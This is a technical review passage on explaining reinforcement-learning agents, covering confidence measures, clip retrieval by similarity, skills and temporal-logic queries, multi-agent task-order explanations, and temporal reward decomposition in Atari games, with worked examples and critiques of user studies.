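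Trinh and colleagues ran a further test that suggests why, training two helper programs on the changed levels to learn when to ask for help. The first received the screen image, and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal representation of the screen. It asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, apparently because it had learned to ask near ledges instead. The agent's network therefore doesn't seem to represent the coin at all. If so, no score computed from that network can detect a misplaced coin. Familiarity uses separate models and might do better, but the coin covers so few pixels that they might miss it too. An anomaly detector run on the raw images did only slightly better than the five confidence measures.

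Israelsen and colleagues list five indicators of an agent's competence, one of which is whether its objectives match the user's intent. The CoinRun agent would fail on that indicator, but they have worked out how to compute only two of the five, expected outcomes and the quality of the agent's decision-making algorithm.

### Tests with people and later work

Neither the paper by Sequeira and colleagues nor the later toolkit paper tested these outputs on people, and both describe their experiments as a necessary first step. The Frogger study tested video clips, so it provides no evidence that anyone makes better decisions after seeing a confidence score, a group profile or a SHAP chart. *IxDRL* is aimed at designers who are experts in reinforcement learning, and tools for operators are planned. Sequeira has since moved towards other problems. In SRI's 2026 interview *Pedro Sequeira*, he describes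 work on personalising language models, coordinating agents built on them and predicting people's intentions.

Other researchers have developed related measures for particular purposes. *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (2025) uses one minus the policy's entropy to decide when an agent can learn with less feedback. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) presents a benchmark for agents that must decide, in changed environments, when to hand control to an expert. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran et al., 2025) treats a situation as unfamiliar when an action's consequences have different probabilities from those in training. Its detector has a guaranteed confidence level, which the familiarity score lacks.

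Even a reliable warning doesn't show what the agent should do instead. *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) points out that a measure of how unusual a state is doesn't indicate which part of the action to change, in which direction or by how much. It therefore proposes a method that detects recurring kinds of change and separately learns how to correct for them.

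## Explaining a decision by past behaviour: similar situations, skills and user queries

An operator who sees a low confidence score still doesn't know what the agent is about to do. One source of evidence is what the agent did the last time it was in a similar situation. Several methods, none of which change the agent, search recordings of a trained agent for either moments like the present one or behaviour that a user describes, then play the clips they find.

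Towers developed three such methods in the 2025 thesis and describes them as the first local explanations to use a memory of an agent's past behaviour. *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (2022) had already stored agents' decisions in a searchable memory, but used it to explain the task as a whole.

### Finding a similar moment

The Dataset Similarity Explanation needs a long recording of the agent's observations and actions. Towers used 60,000 pairs. The method then works as follows:

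1. An encoder turns the present observation into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. It does the same for every stored observation.
2. The method measures the distance between the present embedding and each stored one, and picks the stored observation with the smallest distance.
3. It plays the recording from that point for a fixed number of steps, $n$. Towers set $n$ to 50, which gives five seconds of video.
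4. It rules out every stored observation within $n$ steps of the one it picked, and returns to step 2 for the next clip.

In an invented example, the present observation has the embedding (2, 3), and these are the closest stored ones:

| Stored step | Embedding | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | (2, 4) | 1.0 |
| 1,001 | (2, 4.1) | 1.1 |
| 7,500 | (4, 3) | 2.0 |
| 9,200 | (5, 7) | 5.0 |

The first clip runs from step 1,000 to step 1,050. Step 4 of the method rules out steps 950 to 1,050, so the second clip starts at step 7,500. Otherwise, it would start at step 1,001 and look almost the same as the first. Towers shows two clips because chance can lead to different futures from the same situation.

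The encoder compresses the activity of a hidden layer in the agent's network. Similarity therefore depends on how the network represents a moment, so two frames that look different to a person may count as similar. The search compares only observations, so a clip can begin with a different action from the one it is meant to explain. The algorithm as written also treats the recording as one continuous sequence, so a clip that starts just before the end of a game could run into the next game.

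### Skills and plans

People often describe behaviour by its purpose. Someone who sees a person put a teabag in a mug can guess that boiling water comes next. The Skill Explanation builds on this by using skills, which are repeated sequences of actions with a common goal. An algorithm divides the recording into skills in advance. To explain a decision, the method identifies the skill that the current observation belongs to and plays a recorded example of it, preferably one that contains a similar observation. The clip can start before the matching moment to show what leads up to it. Its length depends on the skill, although Towers had to shorten some very long examples.

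The Plan Explanation adds a short description of each skill, written by a person who has watched examples of it. It also treats the skills as points in a network and estimates from the recording how often each one follows another. For instance, one Breakout agent always began by moving right to hit the ball, and most often waited next for the ball to drop. However, the software could identify only the current skill, so viewers saw a Skill Explanation with a caption and did not learn which skill was likely to come next.

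Both methods assume that examples of the same skill resemble one another. To check this, Towers adapted the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches of DNA. It pairs up the actions of two recordings in order. Two identical actions score 1 and two different ones score 0, while skipping an action in either recording costs 1. The algorithm fills in a table of the best scores so far:

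$$H_{i,j} = \max\left(H_{i-1,j-1} + s(a_i, b_j),\ \ H_{i-1,j} - 1,\ \ H_{i,j-1} - 1,\ \ 0\right)$$

Here $s(a_i, b_j)$ is the score for pairing action $i$ of the first recording with action $j$ of the second. The skill alignment is the highest entry in the table divided by the length of the shorter recording. The next table compares a recording of five actions (rows) with one of four (columns).

| | left | right | left | right |
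|---|---|---|---|---|
| **left** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **right** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **wait** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **left** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **right** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The highest entry is 3, because skipping "wait" gives four matches minus a penalty of 1. The alignment is therefore 3/4, or 0.75.

Towers applied the measure to four games played by a Breakout agent. When Towers labelled the skills by hand, examples of the same skill had an average alignment of 0.49 to 0.56, compared with 0.33 to 0.41 for examples of different skills. The algorithm's skills were much less distinct. Examples of one skill had an alignment of 0.60 with each other and 0.64 with examples of a different skill. They were less distinct partly because the algorithm ignores actions when it forms its groups.

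Very short recordings distort the measure. A recording of a single move to the left has an alignment of 1 with any recording that contains a move to the left, and the algorithm's skills ranged from only one action long to several hundred. A second measure detects this problem by testing whether the lengths of a skill's examples fit a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. The test is strict, because a Poisson distribution with an average of 25 has a standard deviation of only 5. Waiting for a ball can be a single, coherent skill even if its length varies more than that.

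### A survey of what people prefer

Towers surveyed 26 student volunteers about the three methods and two kinds of saliency map. The students saw explanations of agents playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, an underwater shooting game. They rated their agreement with four statements, including that they understood how the agent worked and that they could predict its next action. They also compared pairs of explanations and said which they preferred, if either.

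| Explanation | Mean rating (1 to 5) | Preferred over the saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity | 3.5 | 63% |
| Skill | 3.3 | 87% |
| Plan | 4.0 | 100% |
| Saliency maps | 2.5 | – |

The thesis reports that users preferred the temporal explanations 83.3% of the time, the average of the three percentages. These percentages are less precise than they look, because every percentage in the detailed results is a multiple of one sixth. 26 answers can't produce such percentages, so each comparison may rest on as few as six answers. One sentence in the thesis also puts Grad-CAM, one of the saliency methods, ahead of the Dataset Similarity Explanation by 63% to 17%. The chart shows the Dataset Similarity Explanation ahead, and the 63% and 17% figures match the comparison between the two saliency methods.

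The Skill and Plan Explanations differed only in their captions, so the captions probably account for the rise from 3.3 to 4.0. A person wrote the captions after watching the agent, and a wrong caption might have been just as popular. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer text to graphics regardless of their expertise, but that text can make them rely too much on AI.

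None of the survey questions had a right answer, so a student could agree that the clip made the next action predictable without having to predict one. The students also liked the Skill Explanations even though the underlying skills had little in common. Towers acknowledges that the survey doesn't show whether the explanations are more effective.

Towers recounts an experiment in which chess players solved 56.67% of puzzles with no explanation, but only 24.60% with one type of saliency map. An explanation that looks informative can therefore make people worse at a task. Towers later gave 100 people an objective test that included Dataset Similarity Explanations.

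### Asking to see a behaviour

These three methods start from the present moment, but a user may want to ask about a longer sequence of events, such as what the car does when it is stuck behind another. Saulières found only 13 works that explain sequences of behaviour, compared with 90 on single actions and 176 on whole policies.

Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) introduced ASQ-IT, a system that finds clips matching a user's description. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) describe a revised version and its user studies. Their main example is a four-lane driving simulator in which the agent controls a green car among blue ones.

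An expert first defines a set of predicates, which are statements that are true or false in each frame, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". The software labels every recorded frame with the predicates that hold in it. The user then fills in drop-down menus for the first frame of the clip, the last frame, and a constraint on what happens in between. This small set of menus allows 30,000 queries.

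The system translates each query into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The table applies the logic's four basic operators to two invented three-frame clips. In clip A, the car drives in lane 1 for two frames, then moves to lane 2, and never has a car ahead. In clip B, it stays in lane 1 and comes up behind another car in the third frame.

| Formula | Meaning | Clip A | Clip B |
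|---|---|---|---|
| X lane1 | In lane 1 in the second frame | True | True |
| F behind | Behind another car at some point | False | True |
| G lane1 | In lane 1 throughout | False | True |
| lane1 U behind | In lane 1 until behind another car | False | True |

Suppose a user wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, is clear of it at some point, and ends in lane 4. The query becomes:

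$$(\text{lane1} \wedge \text{behind}) \ \wedge\ F\,\neg\text{behind}\ \wedge\ F\,G\,\text{lane4}$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". In a clip of limited length, $F\,G\,\text{lane4}$ is true exactly when the last frame is in lane 4.

To search the recording, the system turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads one frame at a time and signals when it has found a match. Suppose the query specifies only a start in lane 1 and an end in lane 4, and the car's lanes in seven successive frames are 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4. The automaton reads forwards and signals at frame 6, the first frame where a matching clip could end. A reversed automaton then reads backwards from there and stops at frame 3, the nearest possible start. The system returns frames 3 to 6 and continues searching from frame 7. It reads the recording at most twice, and an average search took about 0.2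 seconds.

The menus were a response to early trials in which people typed requests freely. Many requests, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too vague for a formal search. Newer systems use language models to interpret free text. *TalkToAgent* divides the work among five language-model agents, which choose a suitable explanation method and write and correct any code it needs. Amitai and colleagues are also considering a language model, but they warn that performance could suffer without the menus' limits.

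### Finding a hidden fault

In their first user study, Amitai and colleagues tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. They recruited 40 people online and analysed the answers of 38. Each person matched queries to videos or written descriptions in six multiple-choice questions with four options each. About 90% of participants answered correctly on four of the questions, and they did better than chance on the other two. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the constraint. The study shows that people can learn the menus in about ten minutes, but it didn't test what they learned about the agent.

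The second study tested whether 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI could identify what triggered a fault in an agent. The researchers built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen. From then on, it tried to crash into other cars. The students watched two clips of the fault and proposed possible triggers. Eight then investigated with ASQ-IT, while the other five could look through 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Naming the exact trigger earned three points, including it among several guesses earned two, and a partly correct answer earned one.

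| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score before investigating | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean score afterwards | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Found the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |
| Mean number of clips watched | 30 | 47 |

The students with ASQ-IT improved, while the others got worse on average. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users gave up the correct trigger for a more general one. They complained that they couldn't find clips to test their ideas, and one said that even 100 more videos wouldn't help. The groups were small and started from different levels, so the study can't settle how large the advantage is. The final answer also had to be a single trigger, so three HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users who had earned two points for several guesses had to see their scores go up or down. Still, the reason for the difference is clear. To test a suspected trigger, a person needs clips with and without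 it, and a fixed summary may contain neither.

### Questions about teams of agents

In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) answer questions about the order in which a team completes its tasks. In their example, three robots have to put out a fire, remove an obstacle and rescue a victim. A user might ask why robots I and II don't remove the obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone.

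The method builds a map of the team's recorded behaviour, in which each state lists the tasks that each robot has completed. It writes the user's order of tasks as a formula in a probabilistic temporal logic:

$$P_{>0}\left[\Diamond\left(\tau_1 \wedge \Diamond\left(\tau_2 \wedge \dots\right)\right)\right]$$

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", and each $\tau$ is a task with the robots assigned to it. The formula is true if the recordings allow a sequence of events, however unlikely, in which the tasks happen in that order. If they don't, the software continues running the team, starting from the states that already match most of the request. If it still finds no match, it compares states in which the team completed the failed task with states in which it didn't, and describes the difference in words. It then corrects that step of the user's plan and checks the rest, so that the answer covers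 every failure.

In a study with 88 people, participants used such explanations to judge whether a new plan was possible. They answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly on average, compared with 0.6 for an older method. The older method explained only the first failure, and participants could not answer some questions without knowing the second. The result is therefore stronger evidence for giving a complete explanation than for this particular technique.

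The wording can also be stronger than the evidence. One explanation states that the robots can't remove the obstacle until they have put out the fire. In the recordings, this team never removed the obstacle first, but that could be due to either a rule of the environment or the team's policy.

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extended the approach to teams in which each robot acts only on its own observations. The recordings then don't always show which of two robots finished first, so the explanations list tasks that "may" need to come earlier. In a study, 21 participants predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with these explanations than with separate explanations of each robot merged into one. However, in a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, an explanation contained 153 uncertain conditions and no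 certain ones, so it would be of little use.

### Similar moments with different futures

A clip from the past is a good guide only if the agent will behave now as it did then. Towers says this should be true of an agent whose policy no longer changes. It is true when the inputs are identical, because an unchanged network then produces the same Q-values or action probabilities. But moments that only look alike may differ in ways that change the agent's decision.

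Two frames of Breakout can show the ball in the same place, just above the paddle, when it is falling and the agent has to move at once, or when it is rising and the agent can wait. A single frame doesn't show the ball's direction, and *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examines why agents generally need several frames, even when their networks have a memory. A DQN agent receives four frames, so its network can represent the direction. But the encoder compresses the network's activity into a much shorter list of numbers, and the direction may get lost. If the ball is falling, the nearest stored moment could then be one where it is rising, and the clip would show the agent waiting just when it is about to move.

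Differences in remaining time cause another problem. Suppose a frog at the edge of a road had 80 moves left in the recording but has only three now, and the agent can't observe this number. The agent behaves the same way both times, but the frog reaches a lilypad in the clip and runs out of moves now. The clip therefore predicts the agent's behaviour correctly but not the outcome. If the screen shows a timer and the agent has learned to hurry, its behaviour may differ too, even though the few changed pixels might barely affect the embedding.

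In simulated robot walking and running tasks, *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) changed the state by only 0.0001 and found that the agent's path then diverged exponentially from the original one. Past behaviour can still be useful, because the paths stayed within a region of high reward. From a clip of a walking robot, a user may therefore correctly predict that the robot will keep walking but be wrong about where each foot will land. The effect may differ in strength in Atari games.

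Showing several clips helps because viewers can see whether the clips agree. The software could also select only clips that begin with the action being explained. If a simulator can save its state, a developer can skip the search and run the agent forward several times from the present moment. Recordings are more useful where this is impossible, as with a physical robot.

### When nothing in memory matches

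The Dataset Similarity Explanation always returns a clip, because some stored observation is always the nearest. In the invented example, the best match was at a distance of 1. If the agent met an enemy that never appeared in the recording, the best match might be at a distance of 40, and the method would still play it without warning. Showing the distance, or returning no clip when the distance exceeds a limit, would be a simple improvement.

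Users can easily misread an empty result from ASQ-IT. The agent may avoid the behaviour, the situation may never have come up in the recording, or the system may have discarded the matching clips because they were too long or too short. A user can tell the first two cases apart by removing the condition on the last frame and searching again. If 100 clips then match the start and none ends as described, the situation did come up and the agent didn't behave that way. If the clips are independent, the behaviour probably occurs less than about 3% of the time in that situation.

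A query that returns clips can also mislead. One student asked for clips that ended in lane 1, hoping to see the agent try to get there and fail. The experimenter had to explain that the system shows only clips that satisfy the query. If the car changed lanes successfully in 12 of 100 cases, a user who asked for successful lane changes would see only the 12 successes.

Boggess and colleagues deal with missing matches by having the software collect more behaviour before it answers. They argue that if enough extra runs still contain no match, the team very probably never does what the user described. But in their experiments the software made only ten extra runs of up to 50 steps each. If the behaviour had a 5% chance of appearing in each run, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the ten showed it, and the software would then wrongly explain why the team can't do it.

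## When the agent expects its rewards: temporal reward decomposition

A recording can show what followed a similar moment in the past, but not what the agent expects to happen next. An agent with Q-values already estimates the future reward from each action, but only as a single number. Temporal reward decomposition (TRD), which Towers and colleagues published in 2024, replaces that number with a list of the rewards the agent expects at each future step.

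### Two routes with similar Q-values

Towers and colleagues illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly up or down. Flying up leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points, four steps ahead. Flying down leads to a coin worth 1 point at each of those four steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for flying up and 3.52 for flying down.

These two numbers show that the drone slightly prefers the lower route, but not why. TRD gives [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] for flying up and [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] for flying down, where the first entry is the reward for the present step. Without discounting, both routes earn 4 points, so the drone prefers the coins only because most of them come sooner. A developer who wanted the drone to fetch the chest could work out from the lists that the chest must be worth more than about 4.33 points.

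### Why the list adds up to the Q-value

The user first chooses how many steps, $N$, to list separately. For each action, TRD then gives $N+1$ numbers, which Towers and colleagues define as follows:

$$q^{\text{TRD}}_\pi(s,a) = \left(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\ \ \mathbb{E}[\gamma R_{t+1}],\ \ \dots,\ \ \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1}R_{t+N-1}],\ \ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\right]\right)$$

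Each average is over futures in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy π. The last entry, the remainder, combines all the rewards from step $N$ onwards.

The proof that the list adds up to the Q-value uses the linearity of expectation: the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Suppose an agent receives rewards of 1 and 0 in one game and 3 and 2 in another. The totals are 1 and 5, which average 3. The first rewards average 2 and the second rewards average 1, which also makes 3. This holds even if the rewards depend on one another. The proof separates one reward at a time from the Q-value:

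$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\right] = \mathbb{E}[R_t] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\right] = \mathbb{E}[R_t] + \mathbb{E}[\gamma R_{t+1}] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=2}^{\infty}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\right]$$

After $N$ such steps, the terms on the right are exactly the entries of the list.

Nobody can do this in reverse, as the example of the coin and the key showed, because a Q-value gives only one equation with $N+1$ unknowns. Q-values for the same policy under several discount factors would narrow the possibilities. With a discount factor of 0.5, for example, the upper route is worth 0.25 and the lower one 0.94, which shows that the chest comes late. *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time* (2018) develops a related idea, using the inverse Laplace transform to estimate reward as a function of future time. But an ordinary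 agent has only one discount factor, so Towers and colleagues had to train it to output the list.

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019) came close to TRD in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained separate estimates of the total reward over the next step, the next two steps, and so on, to make learning more stable. They point out that subtracting each estimate from the next gives the expected reward at a single step. For the drone's lower route, the running totals are 0, 0.95, 1.85, 2.71 and 3.52, and their differences are the entries of the TRD list. However, when an agent uses these estimates to learn how to act, the best action may differ from one horizon to another, so subtracting one estimate from another can mix rewards from different policies. A TRD agent has a single policy, which takes the action whose list has the highest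 sum.

### One update, worked through

TRD changes a DQN agent in two ways. First, the output layer is wider because the network outputs a list for each action. With four actions and $N$ set to 40, the network has 164 outputs instead of 4. Second, the training target is also a list, which the algorithm builds from the reward just received and the network's estimates for the next state.

The target relies on the fact that a reward three steps from now will be two steps away once the agent has taken its next step. The algorithm therefore takes the list for the best action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, discounts it once more and shifts it along by one place:

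$$y_0 = R_t, \qquad y_i = \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s',a') \ \text{ for } 1 \le i \le N-1, \qquad y_N = \gamma\left(q_{N-1}(s',a') + q_N(s',a')\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the entry at position $i$, counting from 0. The reward that was last in the next state's list is now too far away to have its own entry, so the algorithm adds it to the remainder. If the game ends at this step, every entry of the target after the first is 0.

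Suppose $N$ is 3, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent has just received a reward of 1. In the next state it can go left or right.

| | This step | 1 step ahead | 2 steps ahead | Remainder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state, going left | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Next state, going right | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Target for the action just taken | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.8 | 3.61 |
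| Estimate before the update | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 3.21 |
| Estimate after the update | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 1.53 | 3.25 |

Going left has the higher sum, so the target uses its list. The target's remainder is 0.9 × (0.4 + 1.6), or 1.8. The target adds up to 3.61, the same as the ordinary Q-learning target of 1 + 0.9 × 2.9. The update then moves each entry a tenth of the way towards its target. A neural network's entries can't be adjusted separately, so training changes its weights to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and target lists.

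Towers and colleagues also tried keeping the ordinary target and comparing it with the sum of the outputs, but the network did not learn the correct list because the error then depends only on the sum. In the example, the sum is 0.4 too low, so training pushes all four entries up by the same amount, including the one that should fall from 0.3 to 0. Adding 0.1 to each would give [0.7, 0.4, 0.91, 1.6] and reduce the error to zero, so training would leave the first entry at 0.7 even though the agent has just received a reward of 1.

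Each entry has its own target. The first entry learns from rewards the agent received, the second learns from the first, and so on. De Asis and colleagues show that this order makes learning stable because no estimate depends on itself. In TRD, however, the remainder depends on itself and all the entries share one network, so their argument does not fully apply. In the 2025 thesis, Towers recalls fearing that so many linked outputs would make training less stable.

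A long list also needs many outputs. To reduce the number, TRD can group $w$ steps into each entry, so that $N$ entries cover $N \times w$ steps. With two steps per entry and $N$ set to 2, the drone's lists become [0, 0, 3.26] and [0.95, 1.76, 0.81]. However, the drone's developer could no longer tell at which of the two steps a reward comes. The printed formula for the grouped target includes one reward too many in its first entry and omits the discounting within the group. This looks like a mistake, because the resulting list would not match the definition.

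### Retraining three Atari agents

Towers and colleagues tested TRD on Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. They started from DQN agents that other researchers had already trained and used QDagger, a method from *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), to transfer the agents' skills to new networks with wider outputs. Each new agent trained for a million steps on stored experience from the original agent, then played for 4 million steps itself. An extra term in the training penalised it for choosing differently from the original, weighted by how the two agents' scores compared. Towers estimates that this took about a tenth of the training the original agents needed, and suspects that training on stored experience also kept the individual outputs from going wrong.

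The researchers varied the length of the list from 5 to 25 entries and the size of the groups from one to five steps. They also tried five ways of dividing 24 steps, such as 24 single steps or four groups of six. They trained every version three times. All the versions approached the original agents' scores, and no setting clearly lowered the final score. This surprised the researchers, who had expected longer lists to need more training. The table shows the final scores of the agents with 25 single steps.

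| Game | Original DQN agent | Retrained agent with TRD |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores come from one training run per game, and the new agents had extra training, so the results do not show that TRD improves play. They do suggest that an agent can learn to output the list without playing noticeably worse. Training was only about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, partly because QDagger also has to run the original network.

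The researchers also compared the two agents' Q-values during training and found that they became similar, especially when each entry covered a single step. This comparison checks only the sums of the expected rewards, so two agents could agree on every Q-value even if one predicted the rewards at the wrong times. Towers suggests that the retrained agent could either replace the original or explain it, though if it only explains the original, the forecasts come from a different network than the one that chooses the actions.

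### Forecasts over 40 steps

For the explanations, the researchers trained agents to predict the reward at each of the next 40 steps, more steps than they had tested when comparing list lengths. The most direct explanation is a bar chart of these 40 expected rewards. The researchers remove the discount from each bar, because otherwise a guaranteed reward of 1 at the fortieth step would appear as only 0.67. Mnih and colleagues had their agents choose an action on every fourth frame in most games. If these agents do the same, 40 steps cover 160 frames, or less than three seconds at the console's normal speed.

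The charts differ clearly between games:

- **Space Invaders:** The agent expects to hit an alien every eight or nine steps. The first two rewards appear as sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead, the next covers steps 23 and 24, and the fourth is spread from about step 30 to step 40.
- **Breakout:** Rewards come about every 15 steps, since the ball has to travel to the wall and back.
- **Ms. Pacman:** The agent expects a reward about every three steps, and the peaks stay sharp until about step 25.
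- **Seaquest:** The forecast is low and vague, with its centre around step 5.

The Space Invaders and Breakout charts match how the games work, because an agent can hit targets only at intervals. In videos of whole games, the peaks move like waves towards the present, which Towers takes as a sign that the agent clearly understands its future rewards. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the training target requires each forecast to match the next one shifted by a step. The waves therefore show mainly that successive forecasts agree. Comparing the forecasts with the rewards that later arrived would be a better test, but Towers and colleagues do not report this comparison.

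Towers and colleagues attribute the blurring of distant peaks to random events in the game and to the agent's own random moves, which made up about 1% of its actions. However, the training target assumes that the agent will take its best action at every later step, so the forecasts leave out those random moves. The game may not be very random either. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that the Atari 2600 is deterministic by design, so the same actions from the same state always have the same result. Unless the researchers' set-up added other randomness, much of the blur probably reflects what the network has not learned or can't see. They leave open whether more training would sharpen the forecasts.

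### Near and far rewards on a saliency map

An ordinary saliency map for a DQN agent shows what affects its Q-value, which combines the rewards it expects at all future times. TRD allows a separate map for each expected reward. Towers and colleagues make these maps with Grad-CAM, which measures how strongly small changes in a network layer's features would affect a chosen output.

In one Breakout scene, the map for the next step highlights the ball, while the map for 40 steps ahead highlights the bricks more than the ball. This makes sense because the ball's position determines whether a brick is about to break, and the remaining bricks affect how easily the agent can score later. A second scene, from mid-game, shows the same pattern.

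A third scene, from near the end of a game, shows the opposite. The ball matters a lot for the distant reward and little for the next one. The researchers say the reason is unclear. The agent may have expected almost no reward at the next step. Because the researchers rescaled each map to the same range, tiny influences on a forecast near zero can look as strong as large influences on a high one. Three scenes, one of which doesn't fit expectations, are too few to establish a rule. Showing the size of the forecast next to each map would help viewers avoid reading too much into it.

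### What would change with another action

TRD produces a list for every action, so subtracting one action's list from another's gives a contrastive explanation. The table shows this subtraction for the drone, with the discount removed.

| Steps ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying down | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Flying up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

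In Seaquest, Towers and colleagues compare firing now with doing nothing. The agent expects a reward sooner if it fires and a similar one slightly later if it does nothing, and after that the two forecasts are much the same. They conclude that an agent that doesn't fire now will probably do so a moment later. In River Raid, a game in which the player flies a plane, one expected reward is 0.8 if the agent moves left and 0.2 if it moves right. In Ms. Pacman, moving left takes the player towards the pellets, and the agent is much more confident of rewards there than if it moves right, where the forecasts stay at about 0.5.

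These comparisons change only the agent's current action. In both lists, the agent follows its usual policy from the next step on, so after moving right in Ms. Pacman it can immediately turn back. Small differences between the lists therefore show that the agent expects to recover from a single odd move, but not what would happen if it kept moving right. To see that, a user would need a method like that of van der Waa and colleagues, which keeps favouring the alternative action for several steps.

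### Turning the forecast into a sentence

Reading a chart of expected rewards takes some knowledge of reinforcement learning, so in the thesis Towers asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to summarise each forecast in one sentence. Towers gave the model the 40 numbers, rounded to two decimal places, and two examples of good answers. Towers also told it to ignore values close to zero, because it otherwise tended to describe this noise instead of the peaks.

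Towers compared three versions of the instructions on two scenes from each of the three games. The first gave no information about the game. The second explained what earned a reward and that the expected rewards could be read as probabilities, and the third also included a picture of the screen. With the first version, GPT-4o described one Space Invaders forecast as rewards of about 0.86 in 2 steps and 0.72 in 11. When the instructions explained the rewards, it wrote that the agent was highly likely to shoot an alien in 3 steps and again in 12. Adding the picture made little difference, which Towers thought was probably because the model had seldom been trained on Atari screens. Newer models may do better.

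The sentences are easier to read, but they contain errors that a user couldn't detect without the chart. The two Space Invaders summaries describe the same numbers, but their timings differ by one step. One cause may be the examples in the instructions, where the first entry of a list is one step ahead, although TRD defines it as the present step. A more serious error is in the summary of a Breakout forecast whose highest value was 0.27. When given the rules of the game, GPT-4o wrote that the agent was likely to break a brick with a "high level of confidence", although the forecast chance at that step was only about one in four.

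Towers considers the summaries effective and expects them to make TRD much more accessible. However, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that people who saw the summaries with the charts picked an agent's goal correctly only 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### When an expected reward is a probability

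Towers and colleagues read the height of each bar as the agent's confidence that it will receive a reward at that step. This is correct when the reward can only be 0 or 1. If the probability of a reward of 1 is $p$, then:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

If the reward is always either 0 or some other fixed amount, dividing the forecast by that amount gives the probability of receiving the reward. With more than two possible rewards, this no longer works. Suppose a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost 100. A forecast of 25 could mean a guaranteed pellet or a 25% chance of a ghost.

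DQN agents usually avoid this problem because they train on rewards limited to −1, 0 and 1. In a game with no negative rewards, each forecast is then an estimate of a probability. In Pong, however, the agent can win or lose a point, so a forecast of 0 could mean that no point is expected or that the agent is equally likely to win or lose the next one.

Limiting the rewards also hides their size, so in Ms. Pacman a bar close to 1 shows only that the agent is confident of eating something, which could be a pellet or a ghost. The forecast matches the rewards the agent was trained on, but it would mislead a user who took it as a prediction of the game score. In experiments in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), an agent trained on limited rewards valued ghosts no more than pellets, while one trained on the full rewards learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

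The network also doesn't restrict its outputs to between 0 and 1. One Breakout forecast in the thesis peaks at 1.03, which can't be a probability. The excess is small, but it shows that the bars are estimates and can be wrong.

Even perfect estimates would not show how the rewards at different steps are related. Suppose the forecast for two successive steps is [0.5, 0.5], ignoring discounting, and each reward is either 0 or 1. The table shows three situations that fit this forecast.

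| Situation | No reward | One reward | Two rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain reward, equally likely at either step | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two independent chances of a reward | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Either both rewards or neither | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The expected total is 1 in every case, but the chance of getting nothing ranges from 0% to 50%. Someone deciding whether to rely on the agent would want to know which case applies. When Towers and colleagues interpret two neighbouring bars in Space Invaders as one hit at an uncertain time, they rely on knowing that the agent can't hit aliens in such quick succession. The chart doesn't show this, and a language model that receives only the numbers lacks this information.

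Towers proposes to extend TRD so that it learns a probability distribution for each reward. This would solve the problem of the pellet and the ghost, since a guaranteed reward of 25 and a 25% chance of 100 have different distributions. It would not distinguish the three situations in the table, because each step on its own has the same 50% chance in all three.

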